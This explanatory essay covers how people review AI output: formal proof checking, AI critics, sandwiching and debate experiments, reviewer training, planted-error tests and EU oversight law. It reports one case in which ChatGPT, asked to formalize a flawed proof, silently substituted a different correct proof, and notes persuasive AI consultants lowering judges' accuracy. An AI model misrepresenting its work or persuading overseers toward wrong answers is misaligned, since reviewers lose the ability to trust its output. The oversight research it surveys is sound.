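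Software tests require more knowledge, because somebody has to decide what to test. Suppose an online shop takes 10% off a £100 order and charges £5 for delivery, so the customer should pay £95. An AI writes code that also takes 10% off the delivery charge, then writes a test that expects £94.50. The code passes because the test contains the same mistake. A shopkeeper who can't program could still catch this if the AI showed her the test as a plain example, since she knows her own prices. She is much less likely to ask for a test of whether strangers can read her customers' addresses, so a security specialist would have to suggest it.

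### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics has the strictest automatic check. A person or an AI can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check whether every step follows from earlier ones. Someone who couldn't follow the proof can still run this check, and it is more reliable than an expert's reading.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, most of them the work of an unreleased AI model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of many of the proofs and warned that results without one might contain errors. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's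 *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

A day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable but worried about the more than half that had no Lean version.

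Experts can't quickly make up for the missing checks. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an authority on Lean, went through 30 manuscripts in his own field. Only seven seemed relevant and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expected mathematicians to take a long time to accept the results.

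A reviewer may have to reject most of the proofs an AI produces. *LeanMarathon* (2026) relays figures from Google DeepMind's earlier attempt at the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the 200 AI solutions that DeepMind's researchers graded, only 13 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". The rate for OpenAI's newer model may be far higher, but without a mechanical check, a set of solutions like DeepMind's would be of little use to somebody who can't tell good proofs from bad ones.

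### What a checked proof leaves to judge

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) uses the term "misformalization" for a statement that doesn't match, and distinguishes three causes. Someone may translate a clear written statement into Lean incorrectly. The written statement may leave out details that people in the field take for granted. Or the written statement may itself differ from what its author intended. A Lean expert who doesn't know the field would find each of these harder to fix than the one before.

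In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of Erdős problem 124. Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* whether this was a big deal, and Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem first had to confirm the formal statement. Erdős had left out an important condition in two of the three papers that posed the problem. Aristotle's proof was valid, but it proved the version without that condition, which is easy because it follows from a known result.

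A false statement is easier to catch, because Lean won't accept a proof of it. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements that survived several rounds of an AI's own checks. One used a rectangle to estimate the area under a curve, which can be wrong when the curve rises and falls. The AI kept failing to prove the statements and proposing bigger rewrites, until a human constructed counterexamples. Those repeated failures were at least a warning, which was missing in Problem 124 because the easy version was true.

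Some projects therefore have people review the statements separately. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, built a benchmark from Erdős problems, software translated 17 of them into Lean and a specialist checked each translation against the original. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a similar stage in which mathematicians compared definitions and conditions with the written sources. A statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so Lean saves these experts a lot of reading, but they still need to know the field to check the statements.

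A Lean check may also reveal little about the proof that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT an incorrect written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, because the expression equals (x + 1)(x − 1)², but the proof used (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to put that proof into Lean, it returned a different one with the right factors, which passed the check. A reader who took this as approval of the written proof would have accepted the error.

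Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. At one step, the paper claims a bound that depends on four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. At another, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. The three researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong. One of them, Anders Hansen, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper would have to check it by hand.

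Somebody also has to judge how significant a result is. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that GPT-5 had found existing papers. He said that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). The people who made the claim knew a great deal about AI, but they needed someone who knew the literature on these problems, and a proof checker would not have helped them.

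### Explanations, confidence ratings and reminders

A treatment plan or a contract has no equivalent of Lean, so designers try to improve the reviewer's judgement instead, for example by having the AI explain its answer. In the research that Columbia DBMI described, explanations helped laypeople by about 13% when the AI was right and harmed them by about 21% when it was wrong. Only the physicians resisted bad explanations. If both figures are percentage points, laypeople gain overall whenever the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. Explanations from an AI more accurate than that could therefore improve a novice's overall results while making the novice worse at catching errors.

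Confidence ratings are easier to use, because anyone can understand a red light. Traffic-light ratings, shown with the AI's benchmark score, helped the AI-trained physicians who used ChatGPT-5.1, but that trial had no laypeople, so it doesn't show whether novices would gain as much. A layperson who sees a red light can't work out another diagnosis as a doctor can, only pass the case on, which would still be useful if a specialist were available. But the ratings have to be right, and the X-ray system that Rainey and colleagues tested could be wrong even when it reported high confidence.

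Other designs prompt people to think about how they are using the AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fractions online and then take a test without AI. Most groups had an assistant that gave guidance by default but, unlike a hint-only tutor, provided a full solution on request. Between problems, some people saw a message about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their skills, with a prompt to reflect on their understanding. Some could earn points for doing more themselves, with 10 for a correct answer reached alone or with general guidance, 5 if they had used an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer. Some got both the message and the points, some got neither, and a control group had no AI.

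The messages cut the odds of asking for a full answer by 53% and raised the odds of success on the later test by 51%. For example, someone who would have asked for full answers to half the problems would ask for about a third of them, and someone who would have solved 60% of the test would solve about 69%. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome.

This is good evidence that a simple reminder can protect practice, and it supports the idea that people can learn with AI if they keep doing the thinking. It is weaker evidence that reminders help people review AI output, since Maier and colleagues measured learning, not whether anyone caught an AI's mistakes. A reviewer who stops to reflect may notice a wrong total, but she won't recognize that the homework adjustment in the tutoring analysis was a mistake if she has never learned why it is one.

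### A second AI as critic

An AI critic can go further than a reminder by pointing to a specific fault. Judging one criticism may take the reviewer much less knowledge than searching the whole document for faults. In the tutoring example, a critic might write that the analysis shouldn't adjust for homework, because homework is one of the things tutoring changes. A teacher who would never have thought of this might well understand the objection.

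Several AI critics can miss the same errors, though. In *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), a mathematician describes having GPT-5.6 Sol translate a paper into Lean. On the second day, the translation revealed gaps in two of the arguments. Several independent AI reviews had missed these gaps, which GPT-5.6 Sol then repaired. This is one author's experience, but it suggests that agreement among AI reviewers is weaker evidence than a formal check, even when an AI carries out the check.

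Critics also raise false alarms, and people may lack the knowledge to dismiss them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, including reviews by AI systems. Some scientists could confirm a criticism from their own work, but one accepted three criticisms of the same paper with an identical comment: "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable." The three criticisms may have been right, but the scientist was judging them by plausibility, as a novice would have to judge the original work.

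Experts can have the opposite problem. *EduPanel* (2026) tested a panel of three AI agents that rates teaching videos. Experts rated the videos themselves before seeing the panel's output, some of which contained planted errors. They agreed much less with the planted errors (an average score of 2.73) than with correct output (3.85). Yet they changed their own ratings in only 17% of cases after correct output and 21% after wrong output. These experts evidently noticed many of the AI's mistakes, but they made little use of its good advice. Novices with no firm view might do the reverse, as the non-experts did in the Barrett's oesophagus study, but the experiment included only experts and so didn't test this.

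### Sandwiching

Researchers who study *scalable oversight* look for ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They test these methods by *sandwiching*, which means choosing a task on which the AI knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants work on the task with the AI's help, and the researchers mark their answers against the experts'. If the participants get as many right as experts would, the help has made up for their missing knowledge, at least on that task.

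Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could chat with an AI model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants did well partly by using their own answer when they knew it and copying the model's when they didn't.

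Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions, and the AI gets 70% right both on those 20 and on the other 80. If the person answers the 20 and copies the AI on the rest, they get 20 plus 56, or 76, right. That beats the AI's 70, although the person never found a flaw in its reasoning. Once the AI also gets those 20 right, it scores 76 by itself and the person adds nothing.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to. They recruited 192 people online and asked them about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions, chatted with GPT-3.5 about them and could then change the answers. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand, but participants knew only that it was correct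 most of the time.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% alone to 71% with the AI, but copying the AI's original answers would have given 75%. They ended up right on 72 of the 192 answers that the AI had got wrong, a detection rate of 38%. The overall score implies that they ended up wrong on about 103 of the 576 it had got right, a false alarm rate of 18%. The 38% overstates their ability to catch errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the AI switched to the right answer during the chat and argued for it. In 40 others, participants noticed that the AI contradicted itself or worked out the answer from what it told them, so some non-experts could catch errors by questioning alone.

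In a second experiment, people had more time and could search the web. The 106 participants, all British freelancers, each answered 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. They saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then searched online for about 20 minutes. Half also got a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. People with the list scored 73% and people without it 74%, so neither group did better than they would have by copying GPT-4's answers. In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

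For every question that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that at least one item on the list could have led a non-expert towards the right answer, though often fewer than half of the items were helpful. Participants still had to recognise which items mattered and interpret what they found. They seem to have lacked the knowledge to do this, although some may simply have been reluctant to abandon an answer they had already seen. The models were also old, and a newer one could write better guidance, but its mistakes would probably be harder to spot too.

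### Debate

In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of an AI model argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. Each copy can win by pointing out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't need to find them. But the method works only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones and the judge can follow the dispute.

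Experiments up to 2024 often compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for a single answer that is right half the time. Recchia and colleagues summarise two of these experiments. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. This is a bad sign for anyone who reviews the output of a single persuasive system. Kenton and colleagues used weak AI models as judges and let the stronger AI argue for the answer it preferred. Debate then had no consistent advantage over consultancy, because it helped the judges when the stronger AI had chosen the wrong answer but hurt them when it had chosen the right one.

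The 2025 experiment with 192 people included a simple version of debate. Before the chat, half the participants read the AI's arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the overall benefit was not significant. They were clearly more accurate on the questions the AI had got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, reading both arguments would suit a reviewer whose main job is to catch rare, serious mistakes. It would not help much with errors that neither copy of the model can recognise.

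### When experts know less than the system

Sandwiching requires experts who know more than the AI, and tasks where such experts exist are becoming harder to find. Specialists wrote the science questions in the GPQA test so that skilled people from other fields could not reliably answer them, even with web access. OpenAI now reports that GPT-6 Astra answers 96% of the questions correctly on Diamond, a selected subset of the test.

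At that level, an outsider who overrules the AI will usually be wrong. Suppose a reviewer catches half of its wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, she would reject two of the four wrong ones and about ten of the 96 right ones. Even if she corrected both errors, accuracy would fall from 96% to about 88%. A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, also summarised by Recchia's team, likewise found that people and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were stronger, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

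GPQA can't show that AI systems know more than every expert, because a specialist wrote each question and knew its answer. The test is also multiple choice, and choosing among given answers is easier than most professional work. But no scientist specializes in every subject the test covers, so for many experts most of the questions would be outside their field.

Recent mathematics provides a clearer case. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do, and that the committee "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. Some mathematicians complain that AI companies are publishing papers almost nobody can understand. Poor writing may be part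 of the difficulty. When an amateur got ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem, an expert had to sift through its poor raw output to find the idea, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*.

Experts can't retrace how the system arrived at a proof like this, so in some ways they are novices too. But they can still judge whether the theorem is the one they wanted, test the theorem against cases they already understand, and ask for a Lean version of the steps they doubt. A novice could run the Lean check but wouldn't know which steps to doubt.

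## How can people be trained and tested as reviewers?

Tools reduce how much a reviewer needs to know, but reviewers still need some knowledge, so schools and employers have to decide how people will acquire it. Some educators want beginners to work without AI until they are competent. Others want to teach reviewing as a separate skill. A more optimistic group expects AI to help people become experts faster.

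### Working without AI first

*Flight rules for clinical AI*, which doctors wrote with aviation experts, suggests hospitals should perhaps restrict trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence. It takes airlines' response to automation as its model. In 2013, the pilots of an Asiana Airlines flight to San Francisco relied on an automatic system to control their speed and didn't realise they had set it up wrongly. The plane became too slow to stay in the air and crashed.

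Airlines now encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights, for example in good weather. Pilots also train regularly in simulators, and the paper puts the European requirement at 48 hours every three years. It proposes similar rules for clinicians, who would handle a minimum number of cases without AI, practise in simulations where the AI fails, and sometimes lose access to it without warning. Hospitals would use the unaided cases to measure whether skills were declining. Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease already tests its human graders regularly, but few other medical services do anything similar.

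Most of these airline rules maintain a skill that pilots already have, so they are a better precedent for preventing deskilling than for preventing never-skilling. The paper also doesn't test whether delaying access to AI produces better doctors.

Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, sets out a more detailed plan, adapted from the one Ke and colleagues proposed in Nature Medicine. Dental students would first learn to interpret X-rays, make diagnoses and plan treatment without having AI generate the answers. Examiners would test them with AI switched off and ask them to explain their reasoning. Students would move on to guided use of AI only after these tests, and later to supervised collaboration with it. Quinn acknowledges that the argument is theoretical and that the early evidence supporting it comes from outside clinical settings.

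In trials of learning with AI, students' learning suffered most when AI gave them answers, while hints caused no detectable loss, so schools may only need to ban AI from giving answers. Quinn's plan already allows beginners to use AI as a study aid, as long as it doesn't reason for them.

Withholding AI can also harm patients. In the Munich study, residents reading brain scans alone missed nearly a third of the aneurysms, but they missed none with the program's help. A hospital could give residents independent practice and still use the program by having them record their own reading before they see its marks. This takes longer, and busy residents may rush the first reading because they know they will see the program's marks afterward.

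Nobody has established what counts as basic competence or how much unaided practice people need to reach it. Competence may also not be a threshold that people cross once, since even experienced programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned less about an unfamiliar library when they had AI help.

### Practising on faulty code

The studies of experts show that people who can do the work may still be poor at reviewing it, so some teachers give students faulty AI output to practise on. Getting faulty output takes some effort in beginners' courses, because AI systems now solve most of the exercises correctly. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) therefore inserted bugs into correct AI code before students saw it.

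Their study covers 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. For a graded take-home lab, the students described a program in ordinary language and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote it in C. The platform ran the code through hidden tests. If it failed, the student saw it unchanged. If it passed, the platform asked the same model for five versions with a realistic bug and showed the student the first one that compiled but failed the tests. If none did, the student saw the correct code, which happened with about 7% of the AI's replies.

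In one task, the program had to count the negative numbers in a list, and a typical inserted bug counted each negative number twice. In another task, the program had to find the position of the last zero, and the bug returned the position after it.

The lab had five tasks, and students had to solve two for credit. Pădurean and colleagues analysed 2,636 sessions, where a session was one student's work on one task. About 90% of the sessions ended with a working program, but the rate ranged from 99% on the counting task to 51% on binary addition. The next table shows what students did when the first reply in a session contained faulty code.

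| | The AI's own error | Inserted bug |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 45% | 68% |
| Wrote a new prompt first | 52% | 31% |
| Fixed the program, among those who edited first | 63% | 92% |
| Median size of the edit | 24 characters | 4 characters |

The inserted bugs were easier to repair because the rest of the program was correct. The AI's own errors often came from a misleading request, so students had to explain the task better or rewrite more of the code. When they wrote a new prompt after such an error, they usually corrected the description of the function or added something they had left out.

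Pădurean and colleagues also report an overall success rate of 90% after inserted bugs and 51% after the AI's own errors. These figures include students who asked the AI to try again, who were counted as successful if its next answer was correct before the platform inserted another bug. After an inserted bug, the AI had already solved the task once, so a second correct answer is weak evidence of the student's ability. The 92% success rate among students who edited the code is a better measure of repair, although these students chose to edit and may have been more confident programmers.

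Students knew from the failing tests that a bug was present, so the study measures how well they could repair bugs, not whether they would notice them unprompted. The bathroom app's maker had no failing test from which to learn that strangers could read her users' data. The lab also gave students little practice in deciding when to accept code. Nearly all of the code was faulty and the tests identified the exceptions, so a student who distrusted every reply would have done well.

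One student compared the exercise to chess puzzles, which help players spot tactics in real games. Like people solving puzzles, the students knew there was something to find, which players in a real game don't know. Teachers could fix this by leaving half the programs correct and hiding the test results until the student has accepted or rejected the code.

No class did the lab without inserted bugs, and the students took no later test, so it is unknown whether they became better at finding errors. About half said the bugs were easy to find and fix. Nearly two-thirds said they understood their own code better than AI-generated code, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

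### Reviewing a doctor's notes

Medical trainees increasingly review notes that AI "scribes" draft by listening to their conversations with patients. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) cites a study at five academic health centres in which clinicians who adopted these tools saved an average of 13 minutes in the records system per eight scheduled hours, while resident physicians saved 94 minutes. Residents will want to use the tools, but writing notes was also one way they learned to reason about patients. According to the paper, no study has measured whether trainees catch the errors in the notes they sign.

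One proposal is to teach four abilities, mostly in simulated consultations. To learn to detect errors, trainees would correct notes with planted mistakes, including omissions, the most common error in AI-drafted notes. The mistakes would become subtler as trainees improved.

Raka and colleagues call the next ability clinical reconciliation, which means judging whether a note with no false statements still misrepresents the consultation. For example, a draft might describe a patient's sore knee at length but mention their chest pain only in the last line. Every fact is right, but the next doctor may attend to the wrong problem. Raka and colleagues would leave this exercise until trainees start working with patients, because it requires knowing what is clinically important.

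Trainees would also write some notes with the AI switched off, to keep up their skills. They would practise deciding when to trust the scribe, both in consultations that suit it and in ones that don't, such as those with several people talking. After each review, they would say how confident they were that they had caught the errors and compare this with how many they had caught. This is useful because someone who knows they miss half the errors can ask for a second reader.

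The framework is a proposal, and Raka and colleagues say it needs testing. They want trainees to learn to write notes themselves before editing the AI's, so the framework doesn't replace unaided practice. They don't specify how long that practice should last.

After each exercise, a supervisor would discuss it with the trainee using DEFT-AI, a method from Abdulnour and colleagues' New England Journal of Medicine review, which also defined never-skilling. The first four letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching. If a resident has accepted an AI's suggestion of pneumonia, for example, the supervisor might ask how she reached that conclusion and which findings support it. The supervisor then comments on her reasoning and teaches her what she was missing.

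DEFT-AI would help reveal residents who can't explain the answers they submit. It depends on supervisors who know medicine well enough to judge the explanation, but they may know less about the AI tools than their trainees do. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) highlight this reversal in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, along with the review's advice that clinicians pause when they can't retrace how an AI reached its output. Following that advice strictly would mean pausing often, since clinicians can seldom retrace the full reasoning of current AI systems.

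### Simulations for new auditors

Deloitte plans to combine unaided work with practice in reviewing. In ICAEW's *How Deloitte is reshaping its audit training for the AI age* (2026), Allee Bonnard, who leads the firm's British audit business, describes a programme for graduates in England and Wales that starts in September 2026. In mock audits, trainees do some of the work by hand, such as a cash reconciliation, which compares a company's cash records with its bank statements. They also review a reconciliation that an AI tool has produced.

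This order makes sense for a reviewer, because someone who has matched payments to a bank statement knows that a cheque may clear a week late and can tell an ordinary delay from a missing payment. But Bonnard doesn't mention planted errors, and if the AI's reconciliations are mostly correct, trainees may get little practice at finding faults. The firm says it will monitor the first group and adapt the programme, but it has reported no results.

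The trainees also take 12 of their 14 professional exams in the first year, and do most of their work on real audits later. Glen McCracken, quoted in PQ Magazine's *A dozen exams in 14 months*, calls this shift potentially dangerous because routine audit work helps build professional judgement. Carl Mayes, in an interview with Thomson Reuters, argues that simulations can provide the missing experience. He wants juniors to complete many simulated tax returns before they see one that software has filled in.

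A simulation has an advantage over office work because its designers know the right answers and can immediately tell trainees what they missed. But it contains only the problems its designers thought of. A real client may lose invoices or give an odd explanation for a payment, and a trainee who has seen only tidy exercises may not know what to ask.

Deloitte could compare the trainees with apprentices who join after college. These apprentices will stay on the established four-year pathway, according to Deloitte's *Early Careers Opportunities in Audit & Assurance*. The firm could give both groups the same AI-made reconciliations with planted errors. The groups differ in age and education, so this wouldn't be a clean experiment, but it would provide more evidence than exam results about whether the trainees can review.

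### Learning expertise from AI

Experts often can't explain everything they know, which is one reason beginners have had to learn by working beside them. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could work out this tacit knowledge from what experts do and pass it on to novices.

The experts were mathematics tutors. The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 conversations that each ended with a pupil's mistake, along with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply to each one. GPT-4o then wrote down the steps the experts seemed to follow. For comparison, the researchers used a three-step guide that an earlier team had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

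The researchers recruited American adults online who had never tutored mathematics and randomly assigned them to five groups. Two groups got these guides and one got none. The other two got different guides written by GPT-4o, one without the conversations and one based on them but limited to three steps. Everyone saw three examples of expert replies and then responded to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for how useful it was and how caring it was, and the researchers compared the reply with an expert's reply to the same mistake. The analysis covers 456 people.

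On average, novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts, and those with the interview-based guide scored 0.43 below. Novices with GPT-4o's first guide, which it wrote from the conversations with no limit on the number of steps, scored 0.09 above the experts. That difference was not significant, but these novices did significantly better than every other group.

People with GPT-4o's guide had an advantage over people with the interview-based guide because they scored higher on caring; the two groups' usefulness scores did not differ significantly. GPT-4o's first guide included advice to acknowledge the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, while the interview-based guide only listed encouragement among many possible strategies. A person can follow the advice to praise a pupil's effort without understanding the mathematics any better.

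The experiment also didn't test whether anyone could find an error, because every conversation ended with a known mistake. The novices wrote their replies soon after reading the guide, so the results don't show whether they learned anything lasting. Another weakness is that the same model wrote the guide and scored the replies, though Cho and colleagues report consistent findings with other models.

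The method might still help reviewers. A law firm could give an AI a senior partner's past corrections to contracts and ask it to list what she checks. The list might include checks she makes without thinking and would forget to mention if she wrote it herself. She would have to read it before juniors used it, because a wrong rule could teach them to review incorrectly (mis-skilling). The tutoring study did not test anything like this.

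Oettl and colleagues, who are mostly orthopaedic surgeons, expect AI to improve clinicians' skills more generally. They argue that doctors learn a little from each AI suggestion because they have to review it and then confirm or override it. They also think that automating paperwork will leave more time for patients and difficult decisions. They cite the calculator as a precedent, saying it freed mathematicians to work on more advanced problems.

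Their evidence includes a study in which radiology residents used an AI tool to score lung disease on chest X-rays. The residents made significantly fewer errors with the tool and agreed with each other more often. But this doesn't show that they learned, since a resident who copied an accurate tool would also make fewer errors.

Doctors could plausibly learn from the small lessons if they form their own view first and later find out what the patient had. Without that feedback, a resident who confirms a wrong suggestion may go on believing it was right. Oettl and colleagues themselves call never-skilling a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling, and they say validating AI systems demands deep medical knowledge. They agree with those who would delay access to AI that a reviewer needs to know the work, and disagree mainly about how likely the harm is.

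### How to test a reviewer

An employer can test reviewers, whatever their training, by planting errors in AI output and counting how many they catch. The test should use the kind of work they will review. It should also include several types of error, because a lawyer who finds every invented case may still miss two clauses that contradict each other. Experts have to confirm that the planted errors really are errors and that the remaining outputs are correct.

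Reviewers should have to say what is wrong with the AI's work. Otherwise, someone who rejects the tutoring analysis because she dislikes its tone gets the same credit as someone who notices the mistaken adjustment for homework. It also helps to have reviewers do a few similar tasks without AI. A reviewer who fails both the review and these tasks probably lacks knowledge, but if she does the tasks well and still misses the AI's errors, more training in the basics may not help her.

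A short test gives a very imprecise result. Suppose a reviewer catches 6 of 8 planted errors, a detection rate of 75%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way of showing the uncertainty in a proportion, runs from about 41% to 93%. It contains the true detection rates that are reasonably compatible with her result, so she might catch nearly all such errors or fewer than half. The formula is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

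Here p is the share of errors she caught (0.75), n is the number of planted errors (8) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.67 ± 0.26. If she catches 30 of 40 errors, her detection rate is still 75%, but the interval narrows to about 60% to 86%.

The length of the test matters most when an employer sets a pass mark. A reviewer who catches half of such errors on average has about a one-in-seven chance of catching at least 6 of 8, but only about a one-in-900 chance of catching at least 30 of 40. These calculations assume that the errors are equally difficult and that catching one doesn't help with the next. An employer who wants a separate result for structural errors needs to include enough of them to measure that rate.

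The test must count false alarms too. Suppose the reviewer also receives 40 correct outputs and wrongly flags 3. Her false alarm rate is 7.5%, with an interval from about 3% to 20%, so she might raise about 30 to 200 false alarms per 1,000 correct outputs at work.

People may also review more carefully in a test than at work, especially if half the test outputs are faulty. At a realistic rate of one error per hundred outputs, a reviewer would have to read 4,000 outputs to see 40 errors. That is too many for an afternoon's test, but an employer could plant errors in ordinary work over several months. Staff should know that errors will be planted, but not when, and someone must remove every planted error before the work reaches a client or patient.

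### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or that banks use to decide who can borrow. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

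Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. A bank could not meet this duty by giving the job to a clerk who isn't allowed to reverse the system's decisions.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Much of the work discussed here, such as ordinary programming or drafting contracts, isn't on the high-risk list.

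Neither article specifies how overseers should demonstrate competence, whether through an exam, minimum experience or a required detection rate. Recital 91, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that competence includes an adequate level of "AI literacy", but a person can know how AI systems work without knowing the tasks they perform. Quinn similarly distinguishes a general understanding of AI from the ability to judge a particular output against clinical evidence and one's own reasoning. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI and still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong.

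Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If a bank's software refuses a loan and an employee only clicks to confirm, the decision may still count as solely automated.

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't define how much a person has to contribute to a decision. The European data protection authorities' guidelines, revised in 2018, require the oversight to be meaningful, not a token gesture. The reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. Organisations should also record the degree of human involvement, but the guidelines don't specify how to show that the reviewer is competent.

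A record of how often reviewers overrule the system would not show whether they are checking its decisions. An employee who approves 99% of them may be clicking without reading, or the system may be right 99% of the time. Planted errors could distinguish the two, but neither law requires an employer to use them.
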